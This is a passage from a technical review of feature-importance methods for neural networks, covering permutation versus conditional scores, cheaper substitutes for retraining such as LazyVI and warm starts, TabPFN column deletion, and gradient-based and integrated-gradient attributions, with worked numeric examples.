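The large gap for x₁ also appears with the true formula, so it comes from the difference in what the scores measure. The gap for x₂ comes from the forest, which learned to use x₂ as a stand-in for x₁. This barely affects the loss on realistic inputs but raises it when shuffling separates the two features. The gap for x₂ is small compared with the score of x₁, but it could make an irrelevant feature look relevant.

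### The housing data

With real data the true formula is unknown, so the two causes are harder to separate. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a network with two layers of seven units on the Boston Housing data, which record 13 features for each of 506 areas. Access to highways and the property tax rate ranked highest on both kinds of score, followed by the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. But the shuffling score for highway access was about 300% higher than its conditional score with shuffled residuals, and about 200% higher than its score with knockoffs.

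The size of the shuffling score alone doesn't prove that the network extrapolated badly, though Borgonovo and colleagues describe the score as inflated. In a linear model, the shuffling score is 1/(1 − q) times the conditional score, where q is the share of a feature's variance explained by the other features. A ratio of four can therefore occur without extrapolation error if the other features explain 75% of the variance in highway access. That is plausible, because highway access and the tax rate are strongly correlated in these data. Borgonovo and colleagues also conclude that extrapolation had a low impact on the network overall.

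Extrapolation was much clearer in a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots gave a score of about 220, although the variance of the house prices was only 84. With the Gaussian transformation and shuffled residuals, the score fell to 0.72. In the SHAP calculation for the same model, some of the altered inputs led to a predicted price of about −1,000 for an area where the actual price was 8.8.

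This regression performed best on the test data, explaining 92% of the variance, compared with 85% for the network and 80% for a random forest. So accuracy on held-out data, which come from the same distribution as the training data, does not guarantee sensible extrapolation. No type of model is always worse, either. Forests had the inflated scores in the simulation, but the forest was the least affected model on the housing data.

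The scores in the regression also depended heavily on the feature model. Knockoffs gave the zoning feature a score of 54, about 75 times the score from shuffled residuals. Both methods are supposed to produce plausible values, and under ideal conditions both should give twice the retraining score.

### Does it change the ranking?

Conditional replacement can make a large difference when deciding which features are relevant at all. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* trained deep networks on 300 simulated examples with 100 features in ten correlated groups. As the correlation within groups rose to 0.8, ordinary shuffling wrongly flagged more than the intended 5% of irrelevant features, while conditional replacement still flagged 5%. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar problem with its own test,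 which wrongly flagged irrelevant inputs 5% of the time when inputs were independent, 9% with low correlation and 32% with high correlation.

The rankings changed much less. In the same simulation with 100 features, both methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones. But this measure ignores the order among the relevant features, which is where the two scores are most likely to differ.

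The study also applied both methods to data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, to predict age, mood, smoking and other characteristics. The rankings were again similar, probably because most of the variables had low correlations. The methods disagreed most when predicting age, where conditional replacement rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary shuffling found important. Which measurements are truly important is unknown, so the 16 could be false positives or could contain real information that is also present in other brain measurements.

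### The objection that it understates correlated features

In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) accept that ordinary shuffling relies on unreliable extrapolation. But conditional replacement gives low scores to important features that are correlated with others, which they consider an equally serious problem and think Hooker and Mentch underweight.

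In the three-feature example, x₁ and x₂ have the largest coefficients but the lowest conditional scores. As the correlation between them approaches 1, those scores approach zero, although a one-unit change in either feature still changes the model's output by as much as before.

This is the same compensation, but without retraining. *Disentangled Feature Importance* shows how extreme the effect can become when one feature determines another. Suppose a network receives a patient's temperature and a flag for whether it exceeds 38 degrees, and the outcome depends only on the flag. The flag scores zero because the temperature determines it, and the temperature scores zero because the flag already contains all the relevant information, yet removing both would lose that information.

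These low scores are right for a hospital deciding whether to drop a single measurement, but Zhu and Apley want to describe how a given model's output depends on each input. They also point out that a correlation in the training data may later disappear, for instance if someone starts to control the two features separately. A ranking that relies on one feature standing in for the other would then be misleading. Their method adds up the effects of small changes made close to real examples.

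Conditional replacement may also leave some extrapolation. The original version for random forests shuffles values within groups of similar examples. Zhu and Apley note that with many correlated features, the groups have to be broad to contain enough examples, so some combinations will still be unrealistic.

Pereira, Stroes and colleagues (2021), in *Covered Information Disentanglement*, make the opposite complaint, that ordinary shuffling measures only the information other features don't cover. They propose a correction that adds the covered part back. Their description fits conditional replacement better. In a linear model with fixed coefficients, the ordinary shuffling score doesn't depend on correlations between features.

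### The defence of ordinary shuffling

For questions about the network itself, breaking the correlations may be the right thing to do. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the features of a real object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. A patient's systolic and diastolic pressure have common causes and move together, but someone running the network can change one input and leave the other alone. To find out what an input does, one should therefore change it without adjusting the rest.

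Their argument concerns Shapley values for single predictions, but it also applies to shuffling. They use a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. Filling in missing features with plausible values gives x₂ half the credit for every prediction, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Breaking the correlation correctly gives x₂ no credit.

Conditional replacement of a single feature correctly gives x₂ a score of zero, because changing x₂ can't affect a model that ignores it. But it also gives x₁ a score of zero, although x₁ determines every output, because the only plausible value for x₁ given the other features is the one it already has. An auditor could face the same problem with a lending network that uses race. If postcode and income predict race almost perfectly, the conditional score for race will be close to zero, while ordinary shuffling can still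 reveal that the network uses it.

Janzing and colleagues tested their view on sensor data from smartphones. In each of 1,000 runs, they fitted a linear model with three inputs and compared each input's Shapley values with its coefficient times its distance from its average. The Shapley values that broke correlations between inputs came closer to this product than those that preserved them. But using the product as the standard presupposes that importance means the effect of changing one input alone, and linear models extrapolate well. The experiment therefore doesn't address Hooker and Mentch's objection.

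*True to the Model or True to the Data?* trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from the Shapley values that break correlations between features. That ranking suits an applicant who wants to change the bank's decision, but the test again changed features separately in a model that is linear on the scale of the measured risk.

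For the opposite case, the study used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Shapley values that accounted for correlations found more of the 40 genes, because they assigned importance to genes the model didn't use. Conditional replacement in a frozen model couldn't do this, since a gene the model doesn't use always scores zero.

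### The reply

The reply to this defence is that a network's behaviour on impossible inputs may be irrelevant even to questions about the network. A hospital's network will never receive a pregnant man's record, so its errors on such records don't affect its performance. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland made this kind of objection for risk management, arguing that evaluating a model in regions with no data can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

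*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both breaking and preserving the correlations between features. Breaking them makes the model extrapolate, while preserving them requires a further model of how the features are related. The same problems arise in choosing between shuffling, which breaks the correlations, and conditional replacement, which preserves them.

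The defence is strongest when the unusual combinations could occur in practice. If a faulty sensor might send another patient's readings, or an applicant might misreport one item on a form, the network's output on mismatched inputs matters, and ordinary shuffling measures a realistic risk. Otherwise, the shuffling score is hard to interpret, because it can depend heavily on combinations that the network will never receive.

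Two simple checks can show when this is happening. Borgonovo and colleagues compare the distribution of a model's predictions before and after shuffling. Predictions far outside the original range, such as the negative house prices, are a clear warning. Another check is to train several networks and compare their outputs on the shuffled examples, as Hooker and Mentch did in their simulation. If the networks agree on real examples but not on shuffled ones, the training data have not determined the score.

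## Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

A frozen network with one feature held at its average is already a network without that feature, except that its weights haven't adapted to the feature's absence. Adjusting those weights should take less computation than training a new network from random weights, and several methods use this shortcut to approximate the retraining score.

Partial retraining is an early substitute for full retraining. Van de Laar, Gielen and Heskes (1997) used it in *Input selection with partial retraining* to find and remove irrelevant inputs. It correctly separated relevant from irrelevant inputs in one regression problem and one classification problem. Newer methods add error guarantees and comparisons with full retraining.

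### LazyVI: correcting the weights with one regression

Gao and colleagues call their method LazyVI, where VI stands for variable importance. It relies on the fact that a small change in a network's weights changes its output almost in proportion. Let h(x) be the output, let ω be a list of small weight changes, and let Φ(x) be the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Then

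new output ≈ h(x) + ω·Φ(x)

where ω·Φ(x) multiplies each weight change by its rate and adds up the results. Finding the best changes is therefore a linear regression, even though the network itself is not linear. The method has these steps:

1. Train the network with all the features on part of the data, and record its loss on the rest.
2. Set one feature to its average in every example.
3. Run the network on each altered training example and record the residual eᵢ, which is the true outcome minus the output.
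4. Compute the gradient Φᵢ for the same altered example.
5. Find the weight changes ω that minimize Σᵢ (eᵢ − ω·Φᵢ)² + λ‖ω‖², where ‖ω‖² is the sum of the squared changes.
6. Add ω to the weights, run the corrected network on the altered held-out examples, and subtract the loss from step 1.
7. Restore the weights and the feature, and repeat steps 2 to 6 for the next feature.

Step 5 is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty is needed because a network often has more weights than there are examples. With 100 inputs and one layer of 50 hidden units, it has 5,101 weights, so with 1,000 examples a regression without a penalty could fit all the noise in the residuals. The penalty also keeps the weight changes small, which the approximation requires. Gao and colleagues choose the penalty's strength λ by cross-validation, separately for each feature.

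The earlier example with y = 1.5x₁ + 1.2x₂ + x₃ + noise shows what the correction does. In a linear model the gradients are simply the inputs. Removing x₁ leaves residuals of 1.5x₁ plus noise, and regressing them on the other inputs adds 1.35 to the coefficient of x₂, exactly as retraining does. A penalty holds this change back. With 1,000 examples, the results are:

| Penalty λ | Coefficient of x₂ after the correction | Score of x₁ |
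|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 2.51 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Extremely large | 1.20 | 2.25 |

The first row is the same as full retraining and the last is the same as mean replacement. A penalty that is too strong therefore overstates the importance of correlated features, though in this example never by more than mean replacement does.

### What the theorem guarantees

Gao and colleagues prove a bound on the error for a penalty proportional to √n, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, √n is about 32, as in the second row of the table. As n increases, this penalty grows but becomes weaker relative to the data.

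The theorem also assumes that the network's width is at least on the order of √n and that extreme noise in the outcome is rare. It further assumes that small weight changes can turn the mean-replaced network's output into the best prediction without the feature, which is hard to check because that prediction is unknown. Under these conditions, the corrected network's typical prediction error shrinks like n^(−1/4) and the error in the score shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the error in the score.

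They also combine the theorem with the theory of Williamson and colleagues to justify confidence intervals. But that theory requires the prediction error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). At exactly that rate, the remaining error in the score can be as large as the sampling noise, so the theorem does not quite guarantee that the intervals are valid.

### How close LazyVI comes to retraining

The intervals did work in a simulation with a yes-or-no outcome and four features, two of which mattered. Over 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each, LazyVI and retraining both had little bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average, including the choice of penalty, while retraining took 7.5 seconds.

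Starting from the trained weights mattered. When Gao and colleagues applied the same correction to a network with random weights, the scores were much less accurate and varied more. Wider networks gave more reliable confidence intervals, as the theory suggests, but took longer.

A more realistic test used ten ocean climate indices to predict winter rain and snow in the southwestern United States. Each index is the average sea surface temperature of one region in the previous summer, and the data came from 40 runs of a climate model. Several indices track El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific, and their regions overlap. Two of them, Niño 3 and Niño 4, together cover the whole region of a third, Niño 3.4. A network retrained without Niño 3.4 can therefore recover much of the missing information from the other two.

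LazyVI's importance estimates for Niño 3 and Niño 3.4 were much closer to those from retraining than mean replacement's, which were far too high. Someone using mean replacement to decide which parts of the ocean to study would have given these two regions too much weight.

LazyVI saved more time on some tasks than on others. Gao and colleagues treated 220 patches of the Pacific as separate inputs and removed between 10% and 99% of them at once, as in a remove-and-retrain test. LazyVI closely matched retraining and took 1.8 seconds instead of 3.2. It saved more time on Shapley values, taking 50 seconds for 100 features, compared with 273 for retraining. Its estimates for the irrelevant features also varied less than those from retraining.

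LazyVI needs a lot of memory for large datasets because its calculation uses a matrix with one row and one column per example, as *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* notes. For 100,000 examples, the matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. The paper adapts LazyVI to yes-or-no outcomes and also gets scores close to those from retraining.

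### Warm start with early stopping

Ordinary training steps can replace the regression. Gao and colleagues removed pixels from the inputs of a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, then took a single training step from the original weights. The result was almost as accurate as a fully retrained network and took a fifth of the time. They had no theory to explain when this would work.

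Sun and Raskutti developed the idea into a general method and supplied the theory. They call the use of the original weights a warm start:

1. Train the network with all the features on three quarters of the data.
2. Set the feature to its average, and split the training examples into an update set and a smaller validation set.
3. Continue training from the original weights on the update set.
4. Stop when the validation loss has not improved for a chosen number of rounds.
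5. Compare the two networks' losses on the remaining quarter of the data.

In the three-feature example, removing x₁ leaves the coefficient of x₂ too low by 1.35. If each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the score of x₁ falls from 2.25 to 0.65 after 10 steps and to 0.45 after 20, close to the retraining score of 0.43. Stopping too soon therefore leaves the score too high, as does too strong a penalty in LazyVI. Training for too long can make the network overfit.

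The original network has already trained on the validation examples. If it memorised them, the validation loss may start out misleadingly low, and training may stop too soon. Setting some examples aside before the first training would avoid this but leave less data for it.

Sun and Raskutti prove that, with a wide enough network and the right stopping point, the mean squared gap between the network's predictions and the best predictions without the feature shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, the same rate as in the LazyVI theorem. For ReLU networks without biases and with inputs scaled to unit length, they prove a faster rate of n^(−p/(p+1)), where p is the number of features. With nine features, the rate is n^(−0.9), which is fast enough to justify the confidence intervals.

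The right stopping point depends on the noise level and the best predictions, both unknown in practice. The validation rule provides a substitute stopping point, but the proof does not cover that rule.

### Simulations and flue gas

Sun and Raskutti tested the method on the same linear example, with 5,000 data points and a network 2,048 units wide. As the correlation between x₁ and x₂ rose, mean replacement increasingly overstated the importance of x₁, while the warm start stayed accurate.

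They also compared it with LazyVI on a simulation with 100 features. The two methods were about equally precise, but LazyVI took much longer because choosing the penalty by cross-validation is slow with many examples. Gao and colleagues had used only 1,000 examples in their version of this simulation. LazyVI may therefore be better for small datasets and the warm start for larger ones.

For their real data, Sun and Raskutti used 7,384 hourly records of nine sensors from a gas turbine in Turkey to predict emissions of nitrogen oxides. The sensors were highly correlated, so all the retraining scores were low. The Shapley values were more informative. Turbine inlet temperature ranked first, while the humidity and pressure of the outside air added little, in line with earlier studies. The warm start came close to full retraining on both measures, and mean replacement tended to give higher scores.

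The time saved was modest for neural networks. Estimating Shapley values for ten simulated features took 2.98 hours with the warm start and 5.44 hours with retraining. The method also applies to boosted trees, for which the same task took 57 seconds with the warm start and 154 seconds with retraining.

### Why the confidence intervals fail at zero

As with other retraining scores, the usual confidence intervals fail for a feature with no unique information. In 100 simulated datasets, Sun and Raskutti's 95% intervals for x₁ contained the true score close to 95% of the time when the correlation between x₁ and x₂ was 0.8 or lower. They contained it much less often when the two features were identical, which made the true score zero.

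For example, suppose the noise has a variance of 1, there are 1,250 held-out examples, and the original network has an error of its own, with a mean square of 0.01, that the corrected network does not share. That error shifts the score by −0.01, regardless of the feature's true importance.

If the true score is 0.43, the standard error is about 0.041, so the shift hardly matters. If the true score is zero, most of the noise in the two losses cancels, so the standard error is only about 0.006. The shift is almost twice that, so the interval misses zero about 40% of the time instead of 5%. More held-out data would raise that rate, because the interval would narrow while the shift stayed the same.

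Sun and Raskutti recommend the usual remedy, which is to use separate data for the two networks.

### One network trained on random masks

One can also train the network to handle missing features instead of correcting it afterwards. During training, randomly chosen features of each example are replaced with zeros, and the network also receives a mask, which is a list of flags showing which features are present. Without the mask, the network couldn't distinguish a hidden value from a real zero.

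*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each mask and hides each feature with probability u. It also hides all the features 5% of the time and shows all of them 15% of the time, so that the network gets enough examples of both extremes.

A flexible enough network with enough data would learn the best prediction from every subset of the features. The retraining score is then approximately the loss with one feature hidden minus the loss with none hidden. Ranking all the features requires training only one network, and scoring a group of features takes only a few more forward passes.

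But few of the random masks hide exactly one feature. If u is uniform, every number of hidden features is equally likely, so with 37 features, about 1 in 1,406 masks hides only a given feature. With 3,200 patients and the extra masks in this recipe, that happens for about two patients per round of training. For retraining scores, it would make sense to hide single features more often.

A network that has never trained with masks can fail badly when inputs are missing. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) describes a network that detects entanglement, a quantum link between particles, from a set of measurements. Masking the first few measurements reduced its accuracy almost to the level of random guessing. The study concluded that every new set of inputs needs a new network. Training with masks might have avoided that, but the study did not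 test it.

Using one network for every subset of features usually loses some accuracy. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which separate models for each subset were quite consistently more accurate than one model for all subsets. The models in that comparison had a related task, estimating from some of the features what a given model would predict from all of them.

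A related approach trains many small models, each on a random sample of the examples and features. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) explains that averaging only the models that never received a feature gives a predictor without it, so no retraining is needed. However, the score describes the ensemble and can understate a feature's unique information. Suppose the target equals one independent feature with a variance of 1, and only a fifth of the models receive it. The full ensemble predicts a fifth of the feature's value, so its mean squared error is 0.64. Leaving the feature out raises the error to 1, so the score is 0.36 instead of 1. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) presents a version with adaptive sampling, meant to predict better while still providing valid intervals without extra data.

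### Tabular models that need no retraining

TabPFN is a neural network for tabular data, pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a table of examples with known outcomes, called the context, along with new examples. It predicts the outcomes of the new examples in a single forward pass, without changing its weights.

Leaving out a feature in TabPFN means deleting its column from the context and the new examples, then running the network again. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) do this in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* to compute the retraining score, which is the loss without the column minus the loss with it. Ranking p features takes p + 1 forward passes and no training.

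These passes take more computation than in an ordinary network because TabPFN compares every example in the context with every other. Doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons. In 2024, Rundel and colleagues gave a practical limit of about 1,000 examples, but version 2.5, which Olsen and Christensen used, accepts 50,000.

Olsen and Christensen tested three ways of leaving features out. They deleted the columns, marked the features as missing in the new examples but kept the full context, or marked them as missing in both the new examples and the context, which gave TabPFN examples of how to predict without them. Their test data included measurements of abalone, a sea snail, with eight features and 3,133 training examples. On these data, one variant of TabPFN had a mean squared error over all subsets of the features of 1.14 with deleted columns,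 5.80 with features marked as missing only in the new examples, and 1.19 with features marked as missing in both.

Some of this error is unavoidable, because a subset of the features contains less information than all of them. But the large error for the second method shows that marking a feature as missing can greatly overstate its importance. Olsen and Christensen think the artificial training datasets contained too few examples with whole columns missing.

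Deleting columns was also fast, taking about four minutes for all the abalone subsets, compared with nearly 12 hours for the best earlier method, though on different hardware. It worked less well when the model being explained was a random forest, whose predictions change in jumps. On the wine data, TabPFN's error was at least 0.129, while separate random forests reached 0.071.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also describes the opposite comparison, which gives the model only one feature and compares its performance with that of predicting the average. This measures how well the feature predicts on its own, and it too takes only one pass per feature.

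Deleting columns from TabPFN, like full retraining, does not measure how much an existing network relies on a feature, though an auditor could easily mistake the quickly computed score for one that does.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares the work needed to rank p features.

| Method | Training needed | Main assumption | Accuracy in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean replacement | One network | Other features can't compensate | Overstates correlated features |
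| LazyVI | One network and p ridge regressions | Wide network, small weight changes | Close to retraining |
| Warm start | One network and p short trainings | Wide network, good stopping point | Close to retraining |
| Random masks | One network, trained on many subsets | One network can learn every subset | Usually below separate models |
| TabPFN with deleted columns | None, but p + 1 forward passes | Data fit the context and suit the pretrained model | Best on smooth models, weaker on jagged ones |
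| Full retraining | p + 1 networks | Each training finds a good network | The usual reference |

The last column combines results from different tasks, so you can't use it to rank all the methods. The only direct comparison between two substitutes is Sun and Raskutti's, where LazyVI and the warm start differed in speed but not in precision.

One way to check a substitute is to retrain fully without a few features, including some that are strongly correlated with others. If the substitute gives much higher scores than retraining for those features, its correction is probably too weak. A lighter penalty, a later stopping point or more training with the relevant masks may help.

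## Gradient-based scores

LazyVI uses the gradient of a network's output with respect to its weights. The gradient with respect to the inputs can rank the features directly, usually with less computation than mean replacement. This gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly, whereas mean replacement and shuffling change the input by a large amount. The two kinds of score agree if the output follows a nearly straight line over the feature's range, but can disagree completely if it doesn't.

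### The basic scores

The plain gradient for example i is

gᵢ = ∂f(aᵢ, rᵢ)/∂a

If a patient's predicted risk rises by 0.02 for each extra degree Celsius of temperature, the gradient is 0.02. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's coefficient, and like a coefficient it depends on the feature's units. If the same network used temperatures in Fahrenheit, the gradient would be 0.011.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which cancels the feature's units. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) multiplies their absolute values. Both versions measure the feature from zero, so a patient's normal temperature of 37 °C would get a high score just for being far from zero. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) instead multiplies the gradient by the feature's difference from its training mean, gᵢ(aᵢ − ā). It also filters the gradients to suppress directions in which the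 model's output rarely changes.

The averaged squared gradient is

G = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ²

Horel and Giesecke (2019) use G in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* to rank features and to test whether a feature has any effect. Engineers also use G to study slow computer simulations, as Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) describe in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*. Multiplying G by the feature's variance gives a score that does not depend on the feature's units.

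The gradient with respect to a categorical input such as blood group is undefined, because there are no values between group A and group B. Many networks first convert each category into a list of trainable numbers, called an embedding, and one can take the gradient with respect to those numbers instead.

### From single predictions to a ranking

Most gradient scores describe a single prediction, so ranking the features of a dataset requires combining scores across examples. Simple averaging can fail because positive and negative gradients cancel. If a network outputs the square of a feature that is +1 in half the examples and −1 in the rest, the gradients are 2 and −2, and their average is zero.

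Varma (2020), in *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, averages the gradients before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative gradients can cancel. Body temperature, for example, could get a score near zero if both fever and hypothermia raise the predicted risk. Horel and Giesecke avoid this problem by squaring each gradient before averaging, which also separates large effects from small ones more clearly. Averaging the absolute values also prevents the cancellation.

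Scores measured from the mean also average to zero for every feature in a linear model, because gᵢ(aᵢ − ā) is β times the distance from the average, and these distances add up to zero. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which forecasts Singapore's economic growth, describes averaging a related score over observations, with either zero or the training mean as the reference point. With the mean, one has to square the scores or take their absolute values before averaging.

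For a feature made of several inputs, one should add the products gᵢ(aᵢ − ā) within each example before squaring. In the thermometer network with weights 2 and −1, the inputs' separate scores are 16 and 4. Adding the products first gives a score of 4 for the pair, the same as mean replacement.

### The link to mean replacement

A Taylor expansion estimates a function's value at one point from its derivatives at another. Let eᵢ be the network's error on example i, yᵢ − f(aᵢ, rᵢ), and let hᵢ be the second derivative of its output with respect to the feature. Up to second order, moving the feature to its mean raises the squared error by

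2eᵢgᵢ(aᵢ − ā) + (gᵢ² − eᵢhᵢ)(aᵢ − ā)²

The first term comes from the gradient of the loss. In a well-fitted network with errors near zero, it nearly vanishes, and so does the part with hᵢ. What remains is the squared output gradient times the squared distance to the mean:

M ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ²(aᵢ − ā)²

In a linear model, gᵢ is always β, so the right-hand side is β²s², which is exactly the mean replacement score after a least-squares fit.

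Real data are noisy, so the errors are rarely near zero. But on the training data, the first term still averages to zero once training has fully converged. For each example, let dᵢₐ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum in hidden unit *a*. The average first-order term for feature j is then

Σₐ wₐⱼ [ x̄ⱼ · (average of dᵢₐ) − (average of dᵢₐxᵢⱼ) ]

where x̄ⱼ is the feature's mean. The two averages in the bracket are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the unit's bias and its weight on feature j. Training stops changing the weights when both are zero, so the whole sum is zero, whatever the loss function. If training also penalises the squared weights but not the biases, the sum is proportional to the feature's total squared weight in the first layer. A first-order estimate then ranks the features by their weights, with all the problems of that approach.

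Shuffling has the same first-order term, because the average of the shuffled values is the mean. Only the second-order term differs. The average squared distance from aᵢ to a randomly chosen value is (aᵢ − ā)² + s², so

S ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ² [ (aᵢ − ā)² + s² ]

For a linear model this gives 2β²s², as before.

### Saturation

The Taylor estimate fails when the output is flat at the real examples but changes between them. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the target equals the feature, and the network computes tanh(5x), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The network outputs about 0.9999 at +1 and −0.9999 at −1, so it predicts the target almost perfectly.

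The curve is nearly flat at both input values, with a gradient of about 0.0009. The squared gradient is 0.0000008, and the distance to the mean is 1, so the Taylor estimate is also 0.0000008. Mean replacement sets the output to 0 and gives a score of about 1. Shuffling reverses the sign for half the examples and gives a score of about 2.

This can reverse a ranking. If the target and the network's output also include 0.01 times a second, independent feature with a variance of 1, that feature has a squared gradient of 0.0001. It then ranks far above the first feature by squared gradient, although its mean replacement score is only 0.0001.

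For independent features and a perfect predictor, half of a feature's shuffling score is the average variance of the output as that feature varies. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016) explain in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* that this variance is at most C·G, where G is the averaged squared gradient and C depends only on how the feature's values are distributed. For a bell curve, C is the feature's variance, so a low G guarantees a low shuffling score. In a linear model, the variance of the output then equals C·G.

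But no such C exists if the values fall into separate clusters. Roustant and colleagues give an example in which the values are spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and the function is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. The gradient is zero at every possible value, yet the output depends entirely on which interval the feature is in. Yes-or-no inputs are an extreme case of this separation, so a low gradient is weak evidence that such an input doesn't matter.

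Gradient-based scores can also overstate an input's importance. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the small, fast ripple 0.1·sin(100x) has an average squared gradient of about 50 but a variance of only 0.005. The function x has an average squared gradient of 1 and a variance of 0.083. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that gradient-based and variance-based rankings can differ greatly in highly nonlinear models.

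The difference may be small when the network's output is smooth. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (2025) reports that the standard importance methods gave very similar results on its smooth tabular data. It used gradients as well as SHAP because they show more directly whether an input pushes the price up or down.

### Integrated gradients

One way to deal with saturation is to add up the gradient along a path instead of measuring it only at the example. Hold an example's other features at their real values and move one feature from its mean to its own value. The accumulated gradient is

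∫ from ā to aᵢ of ∂f(t, rᵢ)/∂t dt = f(aᵢ, rᵢ) − f(ā, rᵢ)

The integral equals Δᵢ, the change in output from mean replacement, however curved the function is. The mean replacement score under squared error is the average of 2eᵢΔᵢ + Δᵢ². In the tanh example, the integral is about 1 or −1, so it gives the correct score. However, one forward pass at the mean gives the same result, so there is no reason to compute the integral.

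The standard method, integrated gradients, moves all the features together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from a reference input x′, called the baseline, to the actual input x. Feature j's score is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline x′ to the example x. The feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. Mean replacement lacks this property, which matters when features interact.

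In the earlier network that multiplies two features, each +1 or −1, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assign half the product to each feature. Each feature's mean squared integrated gradient is therefore ¼, while its mean replacement score is 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. Between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two results somewhat subjective. A replacement score would give each input full credit, because setting either one back to zero lowers the output by 1.

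The table compares the scores on examples from this section and earlier ones, each with a mean of zero as the baseline.

| Output and feature | Squared gradient × squared distance | Squared integrated gradient | Mean replacement | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x₁ + 1.2x₂ + x₃, feature x₁ | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| tanh(5x), x = ±1 | 0.0000008 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁x₂, both ±1, feature x₁ | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
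| x², x = ±1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the feature gives the network no information, yet the gradient is large at every real example.

### What gradients gain and what they don't

The main advantage is speed. A backward pass gives the gradients for all the features at once and, according to Kucherenko and Iooss, takes no more computation than four to six evaluations of the function. For the 3,200 training patients in the intensive care example, that is at most 19,200 forward passes, compared with about 122,000 for mean replacement. Ranking the 3,552 individual inputs would take no more computation with gradients, but over 11 million forward passes with mean replacement.

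For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient computations per example, which would be 64,000 to 960,000 for these patients. Mean replacement usually takes less computation because there are only 37 features.

Plain gradients also use only real examples, so they don't require the network to extrapolate to unusual combinations of inputs. (Integrated gradients use artificial inputs, which blend the example with the baseline.) But real data may not determine the gradients either. The four thermometer networks make the same predictions on every real reading, but their gradients for thermometer A range from 0 to 2.

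Like mean replacement and shuffling, gradient-based scores involve no retraining, so they don't account for compensation. In the three-feature example, the averaged squared gradient ranks x₃ last, as mean replacement does, while retraining ranks it first. Horel and Giesecke's test is meant to reveal the true relation between the features and the outcome, not just what one network does. But their theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that every combination of feature values within a certain range can occur, which rules out features that are exact copies of each other.

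Output gradients also don't depend on the outcomes. If a linear model gives a pure-noise input weight β, that input still gets a score of β², although its shuffling score on new data is zero. Robinson and colleagues therefore use gradients for local sensitivity and shuffling for a feature's overall relevance, and compare the two.

### An early estimate of removal

Using a derivative to estimate the effect of removal is older than most of these methods. In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky estimated how much a network's error would rise without a given input or hidden unit. Testing every unit directly takes a separate pass through the data for each, so they instead multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient α, where 1 leaves the unit unchanged and 0 removes it. The derivative of the error with respect to α at α = 1, with its sign reversed, estimates the rise in error. For an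 input unit, this is the gradient of the loss times the input, with the sign reversed.

With squared error, the estimate shrinks towards zero as the network learns, as the Taylor expansion shows. Mozer and Smolensky saw this in a network with two hidden units. One had learned a general rule that covered 15 of the 16 cases, and the other had learned the single exception. The squared-error estimates were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The network learned the exception last, so that case had the largest remaining error and the most influence on the estimates.

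They solved this by training with squared error but computing the derivatives with absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink as the error does. The estimates became 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception.

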